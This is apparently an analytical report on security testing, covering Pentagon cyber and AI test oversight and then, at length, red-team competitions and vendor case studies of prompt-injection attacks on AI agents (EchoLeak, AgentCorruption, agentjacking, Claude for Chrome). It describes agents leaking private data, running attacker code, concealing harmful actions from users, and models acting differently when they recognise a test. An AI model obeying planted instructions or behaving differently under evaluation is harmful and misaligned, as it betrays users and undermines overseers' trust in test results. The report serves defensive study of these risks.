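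The Air Force tested the cyber defences of the Small Diameter Bomb II, a guided glide bomb, in fiscal 2019. DOT&E judged the testing inadequate because the test item did not represent the production version and the testers lacked the documents and engineering support to determine how sophisticated an attacker they had imitated. DOT&E identified these shortfalls in July 2020 and wrote in its fiscal 2025 report that they had still not been addressed. The Navy had meanwhile declared an early operational capability for the bomb on its F/A-18E/F fighters in October 2023, so the weapon entered early use without an adequate test of its cyber defences. These findings do not show that an attacker could take over the bomb.

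The T-7A, a training jet that Boeing is developing for the Air Force, received more cyber testing at an earlier stage of development. By August 2025 it had been through six rounds of simulated cyber attack, the latest in a Boeing laboratory, and the Air Force had not yet decided to begin production. DOT&E still considered the data insufficient to judge the jet's survivability. Early tests give developers time to fix problems, but testers still need to attack the finished aircraft while its crew is using it.

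### Testing military systems that contain AI

Very little public information exists about how military AI holds up under attack, and most of it describes preparation for testing. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E worked with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, national laboratories, universities and red teams on methods for assessing AI. It held the first phase of a series of tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario, on a technology the AI office had recommended. It also helped set up a permanent test range for AI and arranged to receive models still in development for red teams to practise attacking.

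In December 2024, the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, which sets out how testers and programs should plan and carry out operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual describes procedures, so it can't show how secure any existing system is.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, started the SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). It aims to build an AI red team that can assess battlefield systems under operational conditions and serve as a model for others. Researchers have shown in laboratories that attackers can corrupt training data, mislead a vision system with an altered object, or copy a model. DARPA started SABER because the risk these attacks pose to military systems in use was still largely unknown.

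By fiscal 2025, DOT&E was taking part in events as well as planning for them. In October 2024, its cyber program joined the armed services and outside researchers at the Navy's Crane warfare centre in Indiana to set attacking and defending AI tools against each other. The program also hosted three working groups on assessment methods. AI accounts for only one of the 72 events in the program's fiscal 2025 table. DOT&E completed a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, but its annual report gives only that report's title and status.

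The military is already testing language models for office work. One DOT&E project developed procedures for staff at two commands who use the models to summarise documents. Its stated aim was to save time without losing accuracy or introducing risk, and the team held one field test in fiscal 2025. Another part of DOT&E was developing a tool that summarises intelligence documents and looks for contradictions between them. The annual report describes the benefits of both projects but gives no results from attempts to hijack the models. Classified tests may exist, but no public account of tests on military AI is comparable to the 2018 audit's description of what red teams did to weapons.

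### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The shortage of skilled testers began before the staff cuts of May 2025. In its fiscal 2023 article, DOT&E wrote that the Pentagon's red teams had lost many of their experienced operators over the previous several years, partly because private companies paid better. It expected recovery to take many years. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E again asked for more trained testers and red teams to meet a growing demand for simulated attacks, and said that measuring the risks of AI systems would require people skilled in software integration and data analysis.

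The 2025 cuts applied to DOT&E, not to the armed services' testers. The office had filled only 106 of its 126 civilian posts beforehand, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, so fewer people left than the drop from 126 to 30 posts suggests. Hegseth expected the reorganisation to save $300 million a year.

The cyber program lost fewer posts than other parts of the office. GAO found that its civilian posts fell from 10 to 5 in June 2025 and were back to 9 by January 2026. Over the same period, the land warfare unit went from 19 posts to 4, then 5. The May 2025 figures for the separate units add up to only 89, so GAO's table apparently leaves out some of the 126 posts, but the difference between the units is still clear. A cyber test of a tank or truck also needs someone who understands the vehicle, so the losses in other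 units could weaken cyber oversight too.

DOT&E also lost its contractor staff from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation. The institute managed the Pentagon's raw test data, and the stoppage disrupted DOT&E's access to it for about two months. Reductions in secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programs, which matters particularly for cyber tests because the details of a weapon's vulnerabilities are usually classified.

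The oversight list had grown from 237 programs in fiscal 2021 to 265 in fiscal 2024 before it fell to 173. DOT&E says it reviewed each program by its cost, its importance to military missions, and the interest that Congress or the Pentagon took in it. It merged some entries and removed others. POGO reports a drop from 251 to 152, possibly because it compared lists from other dates. The drop is large by either count, but not all of it is lost scrutiny, because merging entries doesn't remove a weapon from oversight.

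DOT&E's coverage is thinnest in the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's fast track for new weapons. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, but in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list. DOT&E's action officers, the staff who follow individual programs, told GAO that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid some test requirements. GAO did not say it had found a service doing this. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered further cuts to test oversight as part of a plan to deliver weapons sooner.

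GAO's June 2026 warning that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortfalls also relied largely on the action officers. They said they had been given more programs, or programs in fields they did not know well. Their office had just lost most of its staff, so they had an interest in reporting problems, but they would also know which tests they could no longer follow. GAO itself concluded that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of oversight.

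The published totals do not yet show how the cuts affected cyber testing. The cyber program listed 50 events in fiscal 2023 and 72 in fiscal 2025, although it used somewhat different categories in the two years. Because fiscal 2025 was already two-thirds over when the cuts came, a decline would be more likely to appear in the fiscal 2026 results, but a count of events would not show whether experienced people had run them.

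### The missing reports

Those results have been harder to compare with earlier ones since DOT&E removed the links to its old annual reports on 30 July 2026. The office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The Internet Archive recorded a menu with every annual report since 2000 as recently as 14 May. DOT&E also moved its current oversight list behind the access-card system, so the public can no longer easily check which weapons it oversees.

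The Pentagon's worry that AI could help an adversary assemble scattered findings is plausible, since the reports name weapons and describe their shortcomings. But the reports had been public for years, and anyone could have saved copies. Removing the links therefore inconveniences ordinary readers more than it hinders a foreign intelligence service seeking the old findings. POGO also points to a law requiring the Pentagon to post reports like these on a public website.

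Warren and Norcross gave Hegseth until 26 August to explain the decision. The office had not restored public access by the end of August, when Defense News reported that lawmakers were still demanding answers.

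## Controlled tests of agent hijacking

Testers have attacked commercial AI agents under controlled conditions about two million times. Participants in two large public competitions succeeded against every model they attacked. The best models now resist most attacks, but the protection this gives depends on how many tries an attacker gets and how new the attacks are.

### How such a test works

Testers first build an imitation workplace. AgentDojo, an open-source test kit from researchers at ETH Zurich, contains four: an office, a travel service, a workspace in the messaging program Slack, and a bank. Their tools are simulated, so an agent can send an email or transfer money without affecting anyone.

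Testers give the agent a legitimate task, such as paying a bill. The bill, or something else the agent has to read, contains a planted instruction to do something different, such as sending a login code to a stranger. If the agent carries out the planted instruction, the testers count a successful attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

The attack success rate depends heavily on choices the testers make. They can reuse a known set of attacks (a fixed test) or have attackers develop attacks against the particular model or defence, which they can change when they fail (an adaptive test). Testers also decide how much an attacker knows about the agent, how many tries to allow, and whether to leave on the filters that a commercial product would have. Comparing success rates is misleading when testers made these choices differently.

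### From 11% to 81% with new attacks

In January 2025, CAISI showed how much the choice of attacks matters. Its staff used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo's own results. The model is now long out of date, so the experiment is of interest mainly for its method.

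The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then ran a red-team exercise with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to develop attacks for this model. The team developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks it had held back. Its strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The model and the workplace stayed the same, so the rise came from the attacks. The high score could not come from wording that worked only on the practice tasks, because the team had held some tasks back. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which suggests that an attacker can succeed without knowing much about the particular workplace.

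The new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks considerably better than the previous version had, but anyone who looked only at those attacks could have wrongly concluded that it was hard to hijack.

CAISI's staff also spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more damaging tasks, such as emailing a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. They frequently got the agent to carry out these tasks too. Success varied widely by task. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, but it completed a longer task that involved stealing the user's files much less often.

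### 1.8 million attempts in 2025

A public contest can test more attacks than a small team could devise. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI invited the public to attack AI agents on its website for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

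Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and rules to follow, and gave participants a harmful outcome to aim for. In one, participants tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. They did not know which model they were attacking. Software judged the attempts first, and participants could appeal to human experts. Every model broke its rules repeatedly.

In many of these attacks, participants acted as the agent's own user, which is not hijacking. These direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, while indirect attacks, which used planted text, succeeded 27.1% of the time. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose what to attack and how, so differences between scenarios may explain part of the gap. But the gap is large enough to suggest that agents were much worse at resisting planted text than at resisting a dishonest user.

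Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4%. The difference is probably because they define the rate by user session, and a session can include several attempts. The rates for individual models, which ranged from 1.5% to 6.7% according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, fit the lower figure better. Quoting 12.7% as the chance that a single attempt succeeds probably overstates that chance several times over.

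After the competition, the researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attack per goal made the models break their rules for 20% to 60% of the goals. With ten attacks per goal, the rate approached 100% for most models. Some of these models had not been in the competition, so the attacks did not depend on quirks of the models that participants had practised on.

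Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but its resistance to attack did not improve in proportion. Giving models more time to reason also made little consistent difference.

### The 2026 competition on hidden hijacking

Gray Swan's next large study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covered only indirect injection. It reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

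An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user could then miss the deadline without suspecting an attack. In most of the 41 scenarios, a program checked what the agent had done and a language model graded its final answer.

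The organisers gave attackers some help they would rarely have in practice. Attackers could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters around the models. However, attackers had only one turn and could not respond to what the agent did.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked all 13 models at least once. Attempts succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). CAISI helped with the analysis and received the full data.

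Without the concealment rule, every harmful action would count and these rates would be higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those attacks passed the check on the final answer. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% of such attacks passed, which implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. An attentive user might notice the attacks that failed the check, but sometimes only after the agent had sent the data or changed the code.

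Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used ordinary tools, such as email or shopping functions, at a rate of 4.8%. The rate was 3.1% for agents that operated a graphical interface with mouse and keyboard, and 2.5% for coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, which Dziemian and colleagues suggest may have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the lower rate might not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of work.

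The link between capability and robustness was again weak. The researchers found a correlation of -0.31 between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but with so few models the result could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist attacks better. A developer's training methods seem to matter more for robustness than the model's capability.

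The common attacks mostly used text that looked as if it came from the developer, the user or the model's own reasoning. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

To test how well attacks transferred, the researchers reran 2,679 successful ones against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. Attacks rarely transferred in the opposite direction, and none that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A test set made up mainly of attacks on weak models can therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. In the same rerun, 16% of the attacks worked on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is older than the current Gemini 4, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

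Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. That claim seems too strong. The help that attackers received pushed the rates up, but three weeks is a short time, as it was for the weapon testers, and CAISI's experiment shows that better attacks can raise a success rate considerably. Participants also kept succeeding against each model at a fairly steady pace until the end, so they had not run out of attacks that worked.

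Anthropic proposed the competition, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were tested, are among the paper's authors. This could have influenced the choice of scenarios, though the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that participants could not easily favour one company.

### What developers report for newer models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses attacks from later Gray Swan competitions, including one in April 2026. Gray Swan ran 1,810 saved attacks against the model with its safeguards on. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the scenarios. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

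Astra's 8.5% is a much better result than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the competition, because Gemini's figure was the share of single attempts that succeeded. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 74% of the time.

However, Astra was tested on a fixed set of attacks that participants had written months before the model came out, so nobody had adapted them to its weaknesses. In that respect, Astra's result is more like the 11% that CAISI measured before its red team started work than the 81% it measured afterwards.

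OpenAI also runs its own tests with an automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes this attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. Astra resisted 99.79% of the indirect attacks in these tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

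OpenAI's October update reported a weaker result for a sister model, GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. If OpenAI did not change the test between the two results, indirect attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra. A deployer choosing between the two models cannot rely on a result labelled only "GPT-6".

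According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic reported that adaptive attacks on a coding agent using Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a success rate of 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection test.

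An agent's vulnerability to hijacking can depend heavily on its job. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 hijacking attempts, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success over 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

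| Model | Whose attacks | Tries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Competition participants (saved attacks) | 15 per scenario | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Competition participants (saved attacks) | 15 per scenario | 27.0% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own test | Average per attempt | 2.87% |
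| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's GPT-Red | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | Adaptive attacks in Anthropic's card | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Attacks in Anthropic's card | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so these figures describe slightly older models. Resistance to hijacking has clearly improved overall during 2026, although GPT-6 Sol did worse than the release before it.

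One of OpenAI's alignment tests also gives some evidence on hijacking. The company gave agents a browsing task on a computer that also held a simulated message board, where posts urged readers to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, even though it resisted over 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Astra never followed them. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. But the result shows that a model can do well on one injection test and badly in another setting.

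Fixed tests also become less informative over time. In 2025, ten of the attacks that Zou and colleagues had saved were enough to beat most models on nearly every goal. By 2026, a single attack from that set succeeded only 0.1% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the rate stayed near zero even with 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models almost always pass them. Only new attacks can show whether these models have become harder to hijack in general or mainly better at resisting familiar kinds of attack.

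### Why a low rate can mislead

A success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but an attacker may be able to try many times. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and that one attempt tells us nothing about the next. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a *p* = 0.005 chance of success, an attacker who makes *n* = 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 attempts, the chance rises to about 92%.

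Real attempts are not independent, mainly because attacks and tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, one of which is vulnerable to 5% of attempts while the other nine are safe. The average success rate is still 0.5%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the weak one and failed on the rest. The chance of success on a task picked at random is therefore about 10%, well below the 39% expected if attempts were independent.

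In the 2026 competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, and roughly 60 succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally difficult and had received equal effort, about seven would have had no successful attacks by chance. In fact, 24 had none. Participants did not spread their effort evenly, which explains part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

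Tests that allow repeated attempts confirm that the simple formula overestimates the chance of success. CAISI tried each attack on five planted tasks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, two attempts would have been enough to pass 80%, and 25 would have made success practically certain. The attacks evidently kept failing on some tasks however often CAISI repeated them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports similar figures from a Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks.

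| Test | One try | Tries | Forecast if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate for Opus 4.5 was close for ten attempts but far too high for 100. For both Opus models, the measured chances over repeated attempts are still many times higher than the single-attempt rate, so a deployer who looks only at the first column would badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

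Attackers also learn from their attempts, so a low average success rate can understate the risk. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found a working attack on Opus 4.5 therefore has roughly an even chance or better of succeeding with it again, even though the average attempt succeeds only once in 200. That attacker can also use it on other people whose agents run on the same model. Participants in the competition broke several of the less robust models much faster once they had found an effective approach and started reusing it.

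Whether repeated attempts are practical depends on the deployment. An attacker can send an assistant 100 emails, but the user or a filter may notice after the first few. An attacker who posts a single web page may reach thousands of agents.

### How often attackers try, and what they would gain

Laboratory tests measure what happens after an attacker has put text in front of an agent, but not how often attackers do this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* likewise says that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

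Suppose an agent reads 1,000 emails and web pages a day, and 0.5% of attacks on it succeed. If one item in 10,000 contains an attack, the agent will meet one every ten days and be hijacked about once every five and a half years. If one item in ten contains an attack, it will be hijacked about once every two days. The test result is the same in both cases, so a deployer needs data from agents in use to learn which is closer to the truth.

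Real attackers also have different aims. The 2025 competition paid participants for the number and speed of their successes, while a criminal would want money or useful data. Participants in the 2026 competition knew which tools the agent had used and exactly what they had to make it do. An outsider would often have to find this out first, but could keep trying for months and combine a planted instruction with other kinds of intrusion.

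Success rates are also a poor measure of harm. In the 2026 competition, making an agent mark an email as read counted as much as making it insert a backdoor into a company's software. The tools were simulated, with no real money or customers involved, so the tests could not measure the harm from either outcome. Researchers' attacks on products already on sale are closer to real conditions in that respect.

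Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The finding also matters for Claude Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse.

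Those audits looked for misbehaviour by the model itself, so the 43% cannot be applied to injection tests. But the same problem could arise there and distort the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test might be unusually wary of planted instructions and so look safer than it is. It might also follow them more readily because it has concluded that the money and files are not real.

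## Security researchers' demonstrations on commercial agents

Security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider could steal data through commercial AI products or make them run malicious code. A working demonstration proves that a flaw existed in one product at one time, but it is poor evidence of how many customers the flaw exposed and no evidence that criminals used it. These reports also can't establish a failure rate for agents in general, because researchers publish the attacks that worked and seldom list the products they failed to break.

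The researchers in all four main cases here work for companies that sell security products. This gives them a reason to choose alarming names and headlines, but a working attack is real whoever found it. The response of the agent's vendor is a useful check because the vendor has a reason to play the problem down. If the vendor changes the product after a report, the researchers were probably right about the facts, even if the two sides still disagree about how serious the problem was.

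### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's work by finding relevant emails, files and other company material and passing them to a language model. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, told Microsoft that a stranger could steal some of this material by sending the user a single email. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak and called it "zero-click" because the user did not have to click on anything.

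The cause was indirect prompt injection. Copilot treated text in the stranger's email as an instruction and included private data in its response in a way that sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft had built safeguards against this. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, reports that the attack had to get past several of them, including a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and a filter on links.

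Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that the attacker could obtain any data in Copilot's context, which is the text the model is given when it answers. That text could include confidential emails and documents, but it is much less than everything the company stores. CAISI's narrower definition of an agent would exclude a tool that only looks up documents and answers from them, but EchoLeak shows that such a tool can still leak data if it reads strangers' emails alongside private files.

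Microsoft accepted the finding and finished the patch in May 2025, about four months after the report. Aim Labs published in June. The flaw has an entry in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that customers did not have to do anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft also stated that bad actors had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft is in a good position to check this because it runs the service, but outsiders have to rely on its statement.

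Microsoft's advisory calls the flaw "AI command injection", a confusing label because EchoLeak let an attacker read data but not run commands.

Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, but Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. He attributes all of them to a combination he named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. This kind of theft requires all three, though an agent that lacks one can still misbehave in other ways.

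### One agent and its neighbours on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Companies use AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS), to run agents they have built themselves. On 8 October 2026, the security company Zenity published an attack it calls AgentCorruption, which began with one agent and reached the others in the same AWS account and region. Cornelißen (2026) describes the attack in detail in *AgentCorruption*.

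Zenity's researchers built a simple agent that could chat with users and make web requests. They got it to reveal its temporary AWS credentials with a single chat message. This was a direct injection, and the victim was the company running the agent.

A well-designed platform would have limited the damage to that agent. AgentCore runs each agent in its own virtual machine to isolate it from the others, but the credentials also worked outside the platform, and the role that AWS attached to agents by default covered every AgentCore resource in the region. The researchers could copy other agents' source code, read their users' private conversations, call internal agents, and retrieve stored keys for connected services.

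They could also write to other agents' long-term memory. A planted memory remains after stolen credentials expire, which happens within hours. Employees would keep talking to the affected agent, with no reason to distrust it.

"Single prompt" headlines, such as the one on *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026), are accurate about how the attack started but can mislead readers about how it spread. Only the first agent had to obey a malicious message. The researchers then used that agent's credentials to reach the others. Cornelißen notes that cloud security teams have known this pattern for years.

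AWS took more than five months to restrict the default role after Zenity reported it. Zenity reported the exposed credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February AWS made the credentials harder to reach on newly deployed agents, and in April it closed the first report as "informative". The role still had the same permissions when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September, AWS had removed an agent's ability to call other agents, read private conversations or fetch secrets from AWS's secret-storage service, and had narrowed other permissions. Zenity doesn't know when between those dates AWS made the changes.

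AWS still doesn't regard any of what Zenity found as a vulnerability, and a spokesperson described it as "expected and documented behavior". That may be true, but documented behaviour can still be dangerous, and AWS eventually removed the permissions that made the attack so damaging. A tally of vulnerabilities that vendors acknowledge would include EchoLeak but not this case.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already found a similar problem. It reported in April 2026 that AgentCore's starter toolkit created roles with broad privileges across the whole AWS account. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, AWS replied that these automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system". But the toolkit exists to get agents running quickly, so some customers presumably keep the roles it creates. Nobody has published a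 count of how many do, and Zenity's report doesn't provide one because Zenity attacked an agent of its own.

Zenity sells a security product for AgentCore and describes AWS as a partner, so it profits if customers worry about the platform but keep using it. Unit 42's separate finding and AWS's later changes are better reasons to believe the report than Zenity's reputation.

AgentCore also had ordinary coding flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reported two in the software kit that developers use to build agents for it. They could let an attacker run commands inside the isolated environment where an agent executes code, and from there reach AWS credentials. A research team at the security company BeyondTrust found them, according to Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*. Both are command injection flaws in the code around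 the model, so a model more resistant to hijacking would not fix them.

### "Agentjacking" and command injection in coding agents

Attackers can reach someone's computer more directly through a coding agent because coding agents are built to run commands. In June 2026, Tenet Security, a company specialising in AI agent security, demonstrated this on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Each agent was connected to Sentry, which collects error reports from running software. A developer could ask the agent to fix the latest errors, and the agent would read the reports and run commands with the developer's full privileges.

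Sentry accepts error reports from the public because applications running in visitors' browsers need to send them. An outsider could therefore submit a fake report, and the agents treated its text as genuine repair advice. This attack, which Tenet calls "agentjacking", is command injection carried out through indirect prompt injection.

The attacker's code could do whatever the developer could do on that machine. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Tenet's warning that this could expose private source code, cloud infrastructure and the credentials that companies use to build and release software. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Conventional security tools did not catch it because it looked like an authorised developer's agent running commands as usual.

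CAISI's simulated tests had already included the kind of hijacking that Tenet calls agentjacking, so Tenet's description of it as a new class of attack seems overstated. Tenet's contribution was to demonstrate it on popular products connected to a service that many developers use.

Tenet's numbers are less clear. Muncaster reports that the researchers confirmed the attack against more than 100 "real-world targets", with an 85% success rate across the most popular agents. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes more than 100 agents acting on fake errors "in controlled testing". It also reports confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes the hundred as companies whose assistants ran Tenet's test code. These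 accounts don't settle whether the attack worked on working agents at a hundred companies or in a hundred laboratory runs. The first would be much stronger evidence.

The 85% also can't be compared with the rates of a few percent in the public hijacking competitions. The competition rates include all of the participants' failed attempts, whereas Tenet presumably measured an attack that it already knew worked.

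Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning that an outsider could send fake reports to their Sentry accounts. An attacker could use such reports to hijack a coding agent only if the organisation's developers let the agent read them and run commands, so the number of organisations at risk of hijacking is probably smaller.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June and published six days later, whereas Zenity waited roughly nine months. Sentry added a content filter, which can help with reports that pass through Sentry but can't change how a coding agent treats text from elsewhere. According to SC Media, a broader fix remains difficult. Tenet also released its own tool to reduce the risk, so the report promoted its business as well.

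### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Several teams published attacks on AI agents in July 2026. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported a finding that a phishing link could lead to malicious agents being created in ChatGPT. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described four other attacks published over about ten days. One targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which can read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar and act on web pages.

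Manifold Security found that Claude's browser extension could be made to start one of nine built-in tasks by another extension in the same browser. Claude's extension started a task after a click, but it didn't check whether the click came from the user. A malicious extension could imitate the click and get Claude to read the user's mail, documents and calendar.

Here the model carried out what looked like a normal request from its own extension, whereas in prompt injection it acts on a stranger's text as if it were an instruction. The attacker also had less freedom than in the other cases, because only the nine tasks were available and the victim had to have already installed a malicious extension. Getting one installed is harder than sending an email, though people do install extensions without examining them closely.

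Manifold, which found the flaw, rated it high severity with the default settings and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, in which the reading happens silently. The difference is reasonable, since a request for permission at least gives the user a chance to notice a task they didn't start.

Constantin's headline attributes all four July attacks to the same flaw. That may be fair at a high level, because each depends on an agent having access that someone else can use. The remedies differ, though, because programmers know how to check where a click came from but have no comparable fix for prompt injection.

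### Flaws in the model and flaws around it

In three of the four cases, the model made a mistake and the software or settings around it made the consequences worse. In the fourth, the flaw did not involve the model.

| Case | What the model got wrong | What was wrong around it |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Followed text in a stranger's email | Filters failed to stop private data from leaving |
| AgentCorruption | Gave its credentials to a chat user | The default role reached every agent in the region |
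| Agentjacking | Took a fake error report for repair advice | The agent ran commands with all the developer's privileges |
| Claude for Chrome | Nothing | The extension accepted a forged click |

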